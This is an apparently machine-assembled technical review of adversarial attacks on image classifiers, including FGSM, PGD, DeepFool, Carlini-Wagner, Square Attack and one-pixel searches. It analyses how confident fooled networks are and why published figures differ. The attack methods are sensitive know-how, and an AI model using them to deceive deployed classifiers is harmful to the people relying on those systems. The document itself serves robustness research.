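FGSM takes one step of size $\epsilon$ and returns the result without checking whether the predicted label has changed. An image that requires a perturbation of only 1/255 to be misclassified gets the same step size as one that requires 7/255. Across a test set, an $\epsilon$ large enough for the difficult images therefore moves the easy ones far past the decision boundary.

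*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) compared FGSM's perturbations with those of its own attack, which looks for the shortest perturbation that fools the network. For each network, FGSM used the smallest $\epsilon$ that fooled 90% of the images. On a CIFAR-10 Network in Network, the Euclidean length of FGSM's perturbations averaged 12% of the length of the image, and DeepFool's averaged 2.3%. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the averages were 4.7% and 0.19%, so FGSM's were about 25 times as long. This is partly because FGSM changes every colour value equally, including those that hardly affect the output. In the two-class example, though, that makes the perturbation only 25% longer, so most of the excess on GoogLeNet must have other causes, such as the use of a single $\epsilon$ for all images and the curvature of the network.

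The basic iterative method replaces the single step with many smaller ones. After each step of size $\alpha$ it computes the gradient again, and it clips the image back whenever a colour value has moved by more than $\epsilon$:

$$x_{n+1} = \text{clip}_{x_0,\epsilon}\left(x_n + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_n))\right)$$

PGD is the same procedure, usually with a random starting point inside the budget. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) lists the default settings of Foolbox, a library of attacks, as 40 steps, each one thirtieth of the budget. With these settings and no random start, the model still classifies the two-class photograph as a cat after step 14, but classifies it as a dog at step 15, with 52% confidence. Steps 16 to 30 raise this to 90%. The last ten steps change nothing, because every colour value has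 already reached its limit.

PGD goes on after step 15 because the loss has no special value at the boundary. In the two-class example the loss rises from 0.13 on the clean photograph to 0.69 at the tie and 2.3 at the end of the budget. It even gets steeper on the way. One unit of margin is worth about 0.12 at the start, 0.5 at the tie and 0.9 at the end. (The steepness doesn't lengthen the steps, since the sign function discards the size of the gradient.)

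With more than two classes, an untargeted attack of this kind raises confidence only indirectly. The loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the right class $y$, so it has the same value whether one wrong class holds the remaining probability or nine classes share it. But its slope with respect to the logit of a wrong class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k$$

and the wrong class that already leads therefore gets the strongest push. In the ten-class example from the start, with dog at 11.3% and frog at 1.5%, the push on the dog logit is about seven times as strong as the push on the frog logit. The lead usually grows from step to step, which fits the mean confidence of 100.0% that Hein and colleagues measured after 80 PGD steps. A targeted version minimises $-\log p_t$ for a chosen class $t$, and this maximises the confidence in that class directly.

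A PGD attack doesn't always use its whole budget. Dziedzic and Krishnan tuned both PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack to keep the altered image as close as possible to the original, and both attacks cut accuracy to 0%. Adding a little noise to the altered images, or compressing them, brought accuracy back to about 85% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and about 70% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. These figures are not far below the 93.56% and 76.13% on clean images. Examples that lose their wrong label this easily probably lie close to the decision boundary, whichever attack produced them.

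### DeepFool stops just past the boundary

DeepFool looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. For a linear two-class model the answer is a formula. The shortest path runs straight along the weight vector, and the perturbation

$$r = -\frac{m(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2} \, w$$

ends exactly on the boundary.

A deep network has many classes and curved boundaries, so DeepFool repeats the calculation. At the current image, it approximates every logit by a linear function. It estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class $k$ as the logit gap divided by the length of that gap's gradient, and moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary. It repeats these steps and stops as soon as the label changes.

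The steps often converge to a point on the boundary, where the classes tie, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. In the two-class example, this leaves a margin of −0.04 and 51% confidence in dog. A photograph with a clean margin of 10, which the network labels with more than 99.99% confidence, would end with a margin of −0.2 and 55% confidence. If other classes hold some of the probability, the top class can have less than half. This is more likely with ImageNet's thousand classes than with CIFAR-10's ten.

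Real DeepFool examples often lie a little beyond the decision boundary. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) gradually shrank DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded how many still fooled a ResNet-18. The share fell sharply only when the scale neared 0.9, whereas it would have collapsed just below 1 if the perturbations had ended on the boundary. The paper suggests that DeepFool, which typically needs fewer than four steps, sometimes lands well inside the wrong region on its last step and stops there.

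An overshoot of this size raises confidence more for a network with large margins. If the boundary lies at 0.9 of the perturbation and the margin falls at a constant rate, a clean margin of 2 leads to 56% confidence in the wrong class, and a clean margin of 10 leads to 75%. An example just past the boundary in pixel space can therefore still have considerable confidence if the network's margin changes steeply.

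SuperDeepFool shortens the perturbation further by turning it until it meets the boundary at a right angle. Its median perturbation length on CIFAR-10 was 0.10, compared with 0.15 for DeepFool, but it needed 32 gradient computations instead of 14. Its perturbations are shorter because they have a better direction as well as less overshoot, so the shorter length doesn't by itself imply lower confidence.

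### Carlini-Wagner sets a logit gap

The attack by Carlini and Wagner has a setting for how far past the boundary to go. For a target class $t$, it looks for the perturbation that minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'), \; -\kappa\right)$$

The inner maximum picks out the highest-scoring class other than the target. $f$ is positive while that class leads the target and zero when they tie. Once the target leads by $\kappa$, $f$ stays at $-\kappa$, so a larger lead does not lower it further, while the first term still penalises distance. If the constant $c$ is large enough, the search ends where the target leads by exactly $\kappa$. *CAAD 2018* (2018) gives an untargeted form, in which the strongest wrong class takes the place of the target.

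The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes $\kappa$ as the margin between logits that an example needs to count as a success. Software libraries call $\kappa$ the "confidence", which is misleading because it isn't a probability.

Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works, with 10,000 optimisation steps in each round. They set $\kappa$ to 0 in their main experiments, so the ideal solution was an exact tie. Image files store whole brightness levels, so the solution then had to be rounded. In the two-class example, rounding typically shifts the margin by about 0.003, but at a margin of zero that is enough to change the prediction from dog back to cat. When rounding spoiled an example, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time, and this search never failed.

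Carlini and Wagner also tried objectives that use the softmax probability instead of the logits, but these worked worse. On the straight line from a clean image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. If the other logits also change at a steady rate, the target's probability follows an S-shaped curve. It hardly changes near the clean image, rises steeply around the boundary and levels off near 100%. For one such objective, they measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the clean image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. No single value of $c$ suits both, which is why these objectives worked worse. The curve also means that an attacker who wants high confidence gains the most from the first short distance past the boundary.

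### What kappa guarantees

Suppose the target leads each of the other $K-1$ classes by at least $\kappa$. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{z_t}$ gives

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{i \neq t} e^{-(z_t - z_i)}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-\kappa}}$$

The confidence equals this lower bound when every other class's logit is exactly $\kappa$ below the top logit. If one is $\kappa$ below and the rest are far lower, the confidence is close to $1/(1+e^{-\kappa})$, however many classes there are.

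| $\kappa$ | Guaranteed, 10 classes | Guaranteed, 1,000 classes | Only two classes compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 45% | 0.7% | 88% |
| 5 | 94% | 13% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 96% | 99.995% |

A setting of 5 thus guarantees a confident mistake on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Solving the bound for $\kappa$ gives the setting that guarantees a chosen confidence $p$:

$$\kappa = \log\frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p}$$

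For 99% confidence, the top logit must exceed the others by 6.8 with ten classes and 11.5 with a thousand, if the others are all equal. The calculation uses only the softmax, so it applies to vision transformers as well as to the convolutional networks of 2016.

The distance needed to reach a given $\kappa$ depends on the network. In the linear example, the perturbation has length $(m+\kappa)/\lVert w \rVert$, which is 0.67 at $\kappa=0$ and 2.33 at $\kappa=5$. Doubling all the weights does not move the boundary, but it reduces the length at $\kappa=5$ to 1.5 because each unit of distance changes the logits twice as much. The same $\kappa$ may therefore produce perturbations of very different sizes on two networks. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also places the default examples near the boundary and high-confidence ones generally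 further away. According to *CAAD 2018*, high-confidence examples also often transfer better to other networks.

### Confidence against kappa on CIFAR-10

Dziedzic and Krishnan tested the effect of $\kappa$ on one of their CIFAR-10 networks (the paper uses ResNet-18, ResNet-20 and VGG-16). They ran the attack on 1,000 test images each for $\kappa$ = 0, 10 and 100, and on the whole test set for $\kappa$ = 1,000. For each value, they increased the strength of the attack and averaged the network's confidence in the adversarial class.

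At $\kappa=0$, confidence was low. At $\kappa$ of about 10, it could reach almost 100%, but only when the attack was very strong. Average confidence was highest at $\kappa$ of about 1,000. Dziedzic and Krishnan call these results inconsistent because they had expected the highest $\kappa$ to give the highest confidence throughout.

The bound explains part of the puzzle, because with ten classes a lead of 10 already guarantees 99.96% confidence, and a higher $\kappa$ can add almost nothing. The role of attack strength is also less strange if strength here means the constant $c$, as it appears to in their other Carlini-Wagner experiments. In the linear example, for a perturbation of length $s$ along the weight vector, the attack minimizes $s^2 + c \max(2-3s, -\kappa)$. The minimum is at $s = 1.5c$ unless the lead reaches $\kappa$ first. With $c=1$, the attack stops at a lead of 2.5 and 92%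 confidence, whether $\kappa$ is 10, 100 or 1,000. Reaching a lead of 10 requires a $c$ of about 2.7. At $\kappa=0$, a larger $c$ doesn't take the attack past the tie.

So $\kappa$ limits the lead, and the attack never reaches that limit when $c$ is too small. This doesn't explain why the setting of 1,000 gave the highest average. That setting is also not quite comparable with the others, because it was tested on ten times as many images.

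In the same experiments, the loss for the predicted class had a smaller gradient than the loss for any other class on 99% of the original images, but on only 1% of the $\kappa=0$ adversarial images. The gradient of $-\log p$ shrinks as $p$ approaches one, but the $\kappa=0$ examples are near-ties, so the predicted class's probability is well below one.

### Square Attack: a random search that can stop early

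Square Attack is a score-based black-box method. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, write its objective as

$$\min_{x'} \left\{ f_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x') \right\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x'-x \rVert_p \leq \epsilon$$

where $f_k$ is the network's score for class $k$. The attack changes a random square patch of the image, asks the network for new scores, and keeps the change if the lead of the right class has shrunk. Jung and colleagues allow 5,000 such tries per image.

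Like the Carlini-Wagner loss at a very high $\kappa$, this objective keeps rewarding a larger lead for the wrong class. The stopping rule is what usually limits the confidence. Black-box attackers want few queries, so implementations commonly stop on an image once its label changes. The last accepted patch then determines the confidence. If it moves the margin in the two-class example from 0.1 to −0.2, the dog class ends at 55% confidence. Without the early stop, the search could use its remaining queries to lower the margin further, which would raise the confidence without changing the success rate.

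Square Attack also fills its patches with changes of the full permitted size, so low confidence here doesn't imply a small perturbation. DeepFool's examples have low confidence because they are close to the original image, whereas Square Attack's can be as far from it as PGD's, but in a less effective direction.

### When a larger step lowers the confidence

Jung and colleagues ran FGSM on CIFAR-10 at eleven values of $\epsilon$ against all 6,466 distinct designs in NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of small image classifiers that share one training recipe. As $\epsilon$ increased, the networks' mean confidence in correct predictions fell, while their confidence in wrong predictions rose up to a certain $\epsilon$ and then dropped. The table at the start of this section suggests instead that FGSM's confidence should climb steadily with $\epsilon$.

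The rise partly depends on which images are averaged, because the average includes images that the networks misclassify even without an attack. At the smallest budget, 0.1/255, these images probably make up much of the total. Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images lie closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones, so the networks' confidence on them may well be low at first. FGSM increases the loss on the true label, which tends to push both these images and the newly misclassified ones further into the wrong region.

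The budgets go up in small steps to 8/255 and then jump to 255/255, where FGSM can move every colour value across its entire range. After clipping, each value with a nonzero gradient is either 0 or at its maximum, and the photograph is unrecognisable. If the drop appeared only at 255/255, we would learn little from it about attacks at the usual budgets.

There is a good reason to expect a drop eventually, even so. FGSM relies on the slopes at the clean image, and on a curved model those slopes change along the way. Suppose the margin in the two-class example bends slightly, so that after a change of $n/255$ to each colour value it is

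$$m(n) = 2 - 0.52\,n + 0.02\,n^2$$

The first two terms are the same as in the linear example. The label now flips at 4.7/255 instead of 3.8/255, and at 8/255 the confidence in dog is 71% instead of 90%. That confidence peaks at 80% at 13/255 and falls to 60% at 20/255. Beyond about 21/255, the classifier labels the picture as a cat again.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw something like the last stage in practice. On some datasets, FGSM could not fool a network on every image, even with a very large $\epsilon$. With ten or a thousand classes, confidence can also fall if a third class becomes as probable as the first wrong one. While the two are equally probable, neither can have more than 50%.

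PGD is less prone to this because it recomputes the gradient after every small step. When the old direction no longer helps, the new gradient points another way, and the attack can use the rest of its budget in that direction. PGD can still overshoot if its steps are too large. APGD, the version of PGD that Jung and colleagues took from AutoAttack, shortens its steps as the attack proceeds.

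## How confident are networks fooled by changing one pixel, a few pixels or every pixel?

The attacks in the last section limit how far the colour values may move. A sparse attack instead limits how many pixels change, and lets each of those pixels take any colour. Su and colleagues show that changing a single pixel can make AllConv assign a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog to any of the other nine classes, each time with close to 100% confidence. Such images are rare, though, and the average confidence in their experiments with differential evolution ranges from 22.91% to 79.40%, depending on the images, the network and the search settings.

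### Searching for one pixel

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so an attacker has some 17 billion one-pixel changes to choose from. Differential evolution searches among them using only the network's output probabilities. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the two coordinates of the pixel and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates. In every generation it makes 400 new ones, each from three existing candidates $a$, $b$ and $c$:

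$$\text{child} = a + 0.5\,(b - c)$$

The paper prints a plus sign between $b$ and $c$, but differential evolution normally uses their difference. If the three candidates are at positions (10, 12), (20, 8) and (14, 18), the child is at (13, 7), and the same formula gives its colour. The child then replaces one parent if it is fitter. As the candidates gather around promising pixels, the differences between them shrink and the search becomes finer.

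In a targeted attack, the fitness is the probability of the target class. In an untargeted attack, it is the probability of the true class, which the search tries to lower. The search runs for at most 100 generations. It ends early if a targeted attack on Kaggle's CIFAR-10 images raises the target class's probability above 50%, or if an untargeted attack on ImageNet lowers the true class's probability below 5%. For the original CIFAR-10 test images, Su and colleagues used 300 candidates and 50 generations to save time. The attack changed the pixel's colour values by an average of 123 to 158 out of 255, depending on the network.

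### Searching for a few dozen pixels

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, also began with single pixels. They picked a pixel at random and gave it an extreme value, sometimes far outside the valid range. At the most extreme setting, almost 80% of randomly chosen pixels in a CIFAR-10 image were enough to change the label. No real image contains such values, so they built a second attack, a local search that stays within the valid range and spreads the change over more pixels:

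1. Choose 10% of the pixels at random.
2. Change each of them strongly, one at a time, and record the probability the network then gives the true class.
3. Take the five pixels whose change lowered that probability the most, and multiply their colour values by 1.5. A value that would leave the valid range wraps around to the other end.
4. Stop if the true class is no longer the most probable. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the pixels in small squares around those five, skipping any pixel changed in the last 30 rounds.

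The search allows 150 rounds, enough to change up to 750 pixels, but on CIFAR-10 it typically changes about 30. Like the untargeted one-pixel attack, it lowers the probability of the true class without targeting a particular wrong class.

### One pixel, thirty pixels and all 1,024

Su and colleagues set their results on the original CIFAR-10 images beside those of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, who had also tested FGSM.

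| Network | Attack | Images misclassified | Confidence | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network in Network | One pixel | 35.20% | 60.08% | 1 (0.098%) |
| Network in Network | Local search | 97.89% | 72% | 33 (3.24%) |
| Network in Network | FGSM | 93.67% | 93% | 1,024 (100%) |
| VGG | One pixel | 31.40% | 53.58% | 1 (0.098%) |
| VGG | Local search | 97.98% | 77% | 30 (2.99%) |
| VGG | FGSM | 90.93% | 90% | 1,024 (100%) |

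The one-pixel misclassification rates cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, while the other rates cover the whole test set, including the 16.54% (Network in Network) and 19.79% (VGG) of images that the networks misclassified without any attack. If those images stay misclassified under attack, local search fools about 97.5% of the correctly classified images on both networks, and FGSM fools about 92% on Network in Network and 89% on VGG. The two research groups also trained their networks separately.

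On both networks, confidence rises with the number of changed pixels, but probably more because of when each attack stops than because of the pixel count. FGSM takes its full step on every image, whereas local search stops as soon as the label changes. For each image, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also ran FGSM once for every label in the dataset and kept the best result.

A further experiment of theirs delays the stop without changing the attack's objective. The local search now had to continue until the true class ranked below two, three or four other classes. On Network in Network the results were:

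| Classes that must outrank the true one | Images on which they do | Confidence | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.89% | 72% | 3.24% |
| 2 | 80.81% | 89% | 6.27% |
| 3 | 70.23% | 90% | 6.78% |
| 4 | 60.00% | 90% | 7.27% |

Local search changes about 6% of the pixels and comes within four percentage points of the confidence that FGSM reaches by changing all of them. Part of the rise in confidence under stricter goals may come from selection, because those goals exclude images on which the attack fails to meet them.

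Confidence depends on the network at least as much as on the attack. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also trained versions of their networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard range. For Network in Network, this cut the network's confidence on FGSM's adversarial images from 93% to 55%, and on those from local search from 72% to 47%, although local search still raised the error to 97.63%. For VGG with batch normalisation, confidence on local search's adversarial images was 74%, while FGSM produced no adversarial images.

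### Why the Kaggle images give higher figures

The best-known one-pixel figures, 65% to 79%, come from Kaggle's version of the CIFAR-10 test set. On the original test images, the average confidence is far lower:

| Network | Kaggle, targeted | Original, targeted | Original, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 79.40% | 54.10% | 56.57% |
| Network in Network | 75.02% | 54.20% | 60.08% |
| VGG16 | 65.25% | 49.34% | 53.58% |

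Su and colleagues found that Kaggle's set of 300,000 images includes duplicated, rotated, clipped and blurred pictures, some with a few random bad pixels. They suggest that the cleaner originals are harder to attack because the networks classify them more accurately and confidently. The same pixel change also produces higher confidence in the wrong class when the network favors the correct class by a smaller margin on the clean image. If the best single-pixel change shifts the margin between two classes by 3, the network ends up 88% confident in the wrong class when the clean margin is 1, and 62% confident when it is 2.5. The Kaggle experiment also included images that the network had misclassified, which tend to lie close to a boundary.

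Other differences between the two experiments may contribute. The search on the original images was smaller, and Su and colleagues removed a pooling layer from Network in Network and a batch normalisation step from AllConv. But they mention no change to VGG16, and its confidence under targeted attack still fell by 16 points.

The 50% stopping threshold also affects the targeted figures. The search ends once a candidate raises the target class's probability above 50%, even if another pixel would have reached 95%. If no candidate passes 50%, the search runs to its last generation, and the attack still succeeds if the target is the most probable class, perhaps at 35%. The targeted averages on the original images, 49% to 54%, are about what this rule would produce. This assumes that the threshold applied there too; Su and colleagues say that the settings they don't list stayed the same. VGG16's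 average of 49.34% means that some successes were below 50%.

On the Kaggle images, the average confidences are 15 to 29 percentage points above the threshold, so the final generation must often have raised the target class's probability well past it. This is plausible because the search's candidates can jump to a different pixel or a very different colour. In plots of untargeted attacks, Su and colleagues saw the true class's probability sometimes drop abruptly from one generation to the next.

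Changing three and five pixels on the Kaggle images gave average confidences of 79.17% and 77.09%. According to the body of the paper, both runs used AllConv, which would mean that confidence fell slightly as more pixels were changed. But in the caption of the results table, the five-pixel run is listed under Network in Network, without explanation. If the caption is right, the five-pixel figure should be compared with that network's 75.02% for one pixel, and confidence rose by two points. Because the three-pixel and five-pixel figures may come from different networks, they can't establish a trend.

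### Why random search was more confident on AllConv

Random search fooled AllConv on fewer of the Kaggle images than evolution did, but the network's average confidence was higher, at 87.73% against 79.40%. On VGG16, where random search succeeded only a quarter as often as evolution, it produced the lower confidence. Random search succeeds mainly on easy images, which could explain the AllConv result, but that effect should be strongest on VGG16, where random search misses the most images.

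The scoring rule also favours random search, which is scored only on the highest wrong-class probability among 100 attempts per image, whereas evolution runs nine targeted attacks and every class it reaches enters the average. If one pixel turns a cat into a dog at 95% and another turns it into a frog at 55%, evolution contributes an average of 75%, while a random search that found both would contribute 95%. On the images it fooled, evolution reached between two and three classes on average.

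Taking the best of 100 attempts raises confidence most when many of them succeed. If successful pixels gave confidences spread evenly between 50% and 100%, a single success would average 75% and the best of five would average 92%. Random search's advantage in confidence follows this pattern. It was 8 points on AllConv, where random search succeeded most often, 1 point on Network in Network, and −5 points on VGG16, where vulnerable pixels seem to be scarce. The scoring rule therefore fits the results on the three networks better than selection does, though both probably contribute on AllConv. Separating the two effects would require comparing both methods' confidence on the same images and for the same classes. The size of the random search is also unclear, because Su and colleagues give both methods 80,000 evaluations, which is hard to reconcile with 100 attempts per image.

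### One, three and five pixels on the same networks

In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) make the comparison missing from Su and colleagues' three-pixel and five-pixel runs. They attacked 500 original CIFAR-10 test images on each of three networks, changing one, three and five pixels. They also searched using differential evolution with 400 candidates, and stopped an untargeted attack as soon as the label changed. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the confidence.

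| Network | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 12.80%, 74.01% | 47.00%, 70.12% | 51.20%, 75.35% |
| Network in Network | 21.00%, 66.40% | 67.80%, 63.77% | 75.40%, 66.23% |
| VGG-16 | 43.40%, 70.06% | 88.40%, 69.98% | 92.00%, 73.80% |

Changing five pixels instead of one quadruples the success rate on AllConv and more than doubles it on the other two networks, but the average confidence varies by no more than about five points on any network. The extra pixels push harder images over the decision boundary, but the attack stops once they cross it, as it does with easier images. The pixel's position also affects the success rate more than the confidence. When Wang and colleagues confined the one-pixel attack on VGG-16 to the background, the success rate fell from 43.40% to 18.20%, while the confidence fell only from 70.06% to 67.52%.

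Successful one-pixel attacks took fewer than two generations on average, so most must have succeeded within the first few hundred candidates. The search keeps the best of these candidates rather than the first to change the label. This may explain why confidence is not nearer 50%, as might be expected from an attack that stops when the label changes.

Wang and colleagues' one-pixel confidences are 6 to 17 points higher than those of Su and colleagues on the original images. The easiest network to fool was VGG-16 for Wang and colleagues but Network in Network for Su and colleagues. Differences this large between networks of the same design are a reason not to give much weight to a gap of a few points.

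### The fall on ImageNet

Su and colleagues tested a one-pixel attack on AlexNet using 150 ImageNet photographs. The attack changed the predicted label for 16.04% of them, or about 24, and AlexNet's mean confidence in the wrong labels was 22.91%. They attribute this low confidence to the attack's fitness function, which rewarded lowering the probability of the true class but not raising that of any particular wrong class.

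Suppose a perturbation lowers the logit of the true class and leaves all the others alone. If the true class falls from probability $p$ to $p'$, every other class grows by the same factor, so a rival that had probability $q$ now has

$$q' = q \, \frac{1-p'}{1-p}$$

Take an ImageNet photograph with 30% for the true class, 22% for the nearest rival and the remaining 48% scattered over 998 classes. Pushing the true class down to 5%, the point at which the search stops, gives the rival 30%. Even if the true class vanished altogether, the rival would get only 31%. Now take a CIFAR-10 image with 60% for the true class, 35% for the rival and 5% for the other eight classes. The same push gives the rival 83%. Lowering the true class therefore produces a confident mistake only if a single rival is waiting to take over its probability. Real pixels affect many logits at once, but Wang and colleagues'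 results fit this account. Their untargeted attack also did nothing but lower the true class, and its one-pixel confidence was 66% to 74% on CIFAR-10 and much lower on ImageNet:

| ImageNet network | Success rate | Confidence | Average drop of the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 11.19% | 30.68% | 11.41 points |
| VGG-16 | 3.81% | 38.12% | 13.83 points |
| ResNet-50 | 3.57% | 44.92% | 21.29 points |

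The last column lets us estimate how confident the networks were before the attack. After a successful attack, the original class cannot be more probable than the new one, so its probability on AlexNet averaged at most 30.68%. Adding back the drop of 11.41 points gives an average clean confidence of at most 42% for AlexNet, and the same calculation gives at most 52% for VGG-16 and 66% for ResNet-50. The original class stayed in the top three after every successful attack. So changing one pixel mainly fools ImageNet networks on photographs they were already unsure about, and it changes the probabilities only modestly. The averages for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are rough because they rest on 16 and 15 of the 420 photographs.

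Confidence can fall on ImageNet even when an attack changes more than one pixel. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tested four VGG networks on ImageNet with local search, which changed about 200 pixels per photograph or slightly more, and with FGSM, which changed all 50,176.

| Network | Local search: error | Local search: confidence | Pixels changed | FGSM: error | FGSM: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
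| VGG CNN-S | 93.59% | 29% | 0.43% | 85.51% | 49% |
| VGG CNN-M | 91.36% | 28% | 0.40% | 87.85% | 48% |
| VGG CNN-M 2048 | 92.82% | 29% | 0.41% | 88.43% | 52% |
| VGG ILSVRC 19 | 72.07% | 30% | 0.55% | 85.05% | 52% |

These errors again include photographs that the networks misclassify without an attack, which are numerous for networks of this age. Confidence under local search is as high here as it was under the one-pixel attack on AlexNet, although local search changes about 200 times as many pixels. Confidence is higher under FGSM on every network, as on CIFAR-10, but it too falls from above 90% to about 50%, which may be because the perturbation was small. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan set $\epsilon$ to 1 on the scale these networks use for their input. If that scale has 255 steps, as is common for networks built with Caffe, as these were, each colour value moved by only 1/255.

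### Newer sparse attacks

Later work on sparse attacks concentrates on success rates and search efficiency. Ponponi, Scardapane and Uncini (2022), in *Pixle*, re-ran the evolutionary attack with five pixels and fooled a pretrained ResNet-50 on 47.7% of ImageNet images, but they report queries and changed pixels rather than confidence. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) compares differential evolution with other search methods for one-pixel attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, and counts any change of label as a success. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) claims 100% success on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for a white-box method. According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), the current standard test is sparse-AutoAttack, which runs three attacks and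 counts an image as broken if any of them changes its label, whether the network's confidence in the wrong label is 15% or 99%.

*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) reports high-confidence errors on CIFAR-10, although it generates whole images by evolution instead of altering a few pixels. Its search for misclassified airplanes produced 26,077 images with a top probability above 90% under one fitness function and 103,491 under another. As with AlexNet, confidence depends heavily on what the search rewards.

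*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies and recommends reporting the shift in confidence alongside the success rate. Its abstract says that a single pixel can reliably cause high-confidence errors. That is too strong for the results above, because the untargeted attack fails more often than it succeeds on original CIFAR-10 images, and its average confidence on ImageNet stays below 50%. The review also found hardly any standardised measurements on vision transformers, so the evidence on one-pixel attacks comes almost entirely from convolutional networks.

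## Does higher confidence mean a stronger adversarial example?

Papers often call an adversarial example strong if the attacked network gives it high confidence and weak if it doesn't, a practice that Ozbulak and colleagues criticise. "Strong" can also mean that the wrong class has a large logit margin, or that the image transfers to other networks. Confidence, margin and transfer tend to rise together near the decision boundary, but they stop rising together further out.

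### Confidence stops at 100%

If only two classes compete, a results table with one decimal place shows 100.0% confidence from a logit margin of 7.6 onwards, and in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the computed probability becomes exactly 1 at a margin of about 17. (With a thousand classes, these thresholds can be up to 6.9 higher.)

An attack that continues past this point can still raise the logits. Ozbulak and colleagues started from an ImageNet photograph of an arctic fox, which ResNet-50 labels correctly with 99% confidence, and pushed it towards the class "radio". Three of the resulting images all have 100% confidence in "radio", but their top logits are about 100, 500 and 4,000. On the natural photographs in the ImageNet validation set, ResNet-50's highest logit is about 52, and its highest for "radio" is about 23.

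### Two classes raised together

Extreme logits can also go with a confidence barely above 50%, if the attack raises a second wrong class along with the first. In this invented CIFAR-10 example, the other eight logits are all 0:

| Truck logit | Ship logit | Logit margin | Confidence in truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 98% |
| 20 | 19.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 100 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 52% |

The confidence in truck nearly halves even though the truck logit grows more than twelvefold, because the ship logit grows even faster. Ozbulak and colleagues produced such images on ImageNet by following the gradients of two class logits at once and taking a larger step for the class with the lower logit. From a photograph of an apple, they made a series of images in which the top logit rises while the confidence falls. Raising the logits of more than two classes would lower the confidence further.

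The logit margin is no better a guide here, since it shrinks along with the confidence. Truck and ship have both moved further ahead of every other class, including the true one. This helps an attacker who accepts any wrong label, because a second network that responds similarly will probably choose one of the two. An attacker who needs the label "truck" has almost no margin over ship.

### From VGG-16 to ResNet-50

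Ozbulak and colleagues also measured transfer between AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They took 2,500 ImageNet photographs that all three networks classify correctly, ran 500 optimisation steps against one network, and checked after every step whether the altered image fooled the others. Their main result covers about 2,000 images optimised against VGG-16 and tested on ResNet-50. When the attack raised the score of a single class, VGG-16's confidence jumped to 100% almost immediately and stayed there while the share of images that fooled ResNet-50 rose from 0% to 100%. When the attack raised the scores of two classes, confidence stayed near 60% as that share rose from 0% to 100%.

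The climb to 100% follows from the selection of images, because Ozbulak and colleagues discarded the 200 to 500 images per pair of networks that still didn't transfer after 500 steps. More seriously, they set no limit on the size of the perturbation and required only valid pixel values. Later steps produce larger logits but usually also alter the picture more, so it may fool ResNet-50 simply because less of the original object is left. The experiment therefore shows that confidence can't track transfer once confidence has levelled off, but not that larger logits improve transfer within a budget such as 4/255. Ozbulak and colleagues expect that a penalty on distance would make the perturbation subtler without changing the logits or the confidence, but they didn't include one in their experiments.

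*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that a common test of transfer, an untargeted attack with a loose perturbation budget of 16/255, can overestimate genuine transfer, and uses targeted attacks as a stricter check.

### Requiring a larger gap

Evidence that a larger gap does help comes from image forensics, where networks judge whether someone has manipulated a picture. In *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020) changed four attacks so that each stops only when the wrong class leads by a chosen logit gap. The table gives their results for the Carlini-Wagner attack on a VGG-type network that detects median filtering, a form of smoothing. They tested the images on a smaller network with a different design. Because there are only two classes, the gap determines the confidence. The typical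 pixel change is calculated from the distortion they report.

| Required gap | Minimum confidence | Images that fool the second network | Typical change, in brightness levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.4% | 0.09 |
| 12 | 99.9994% | 50.6% | 0.5 |
| 12.5 | 99.9996% | 70.1% | 0.7 |
| 13 | 99.9998% | 91.2% | 1.0 |

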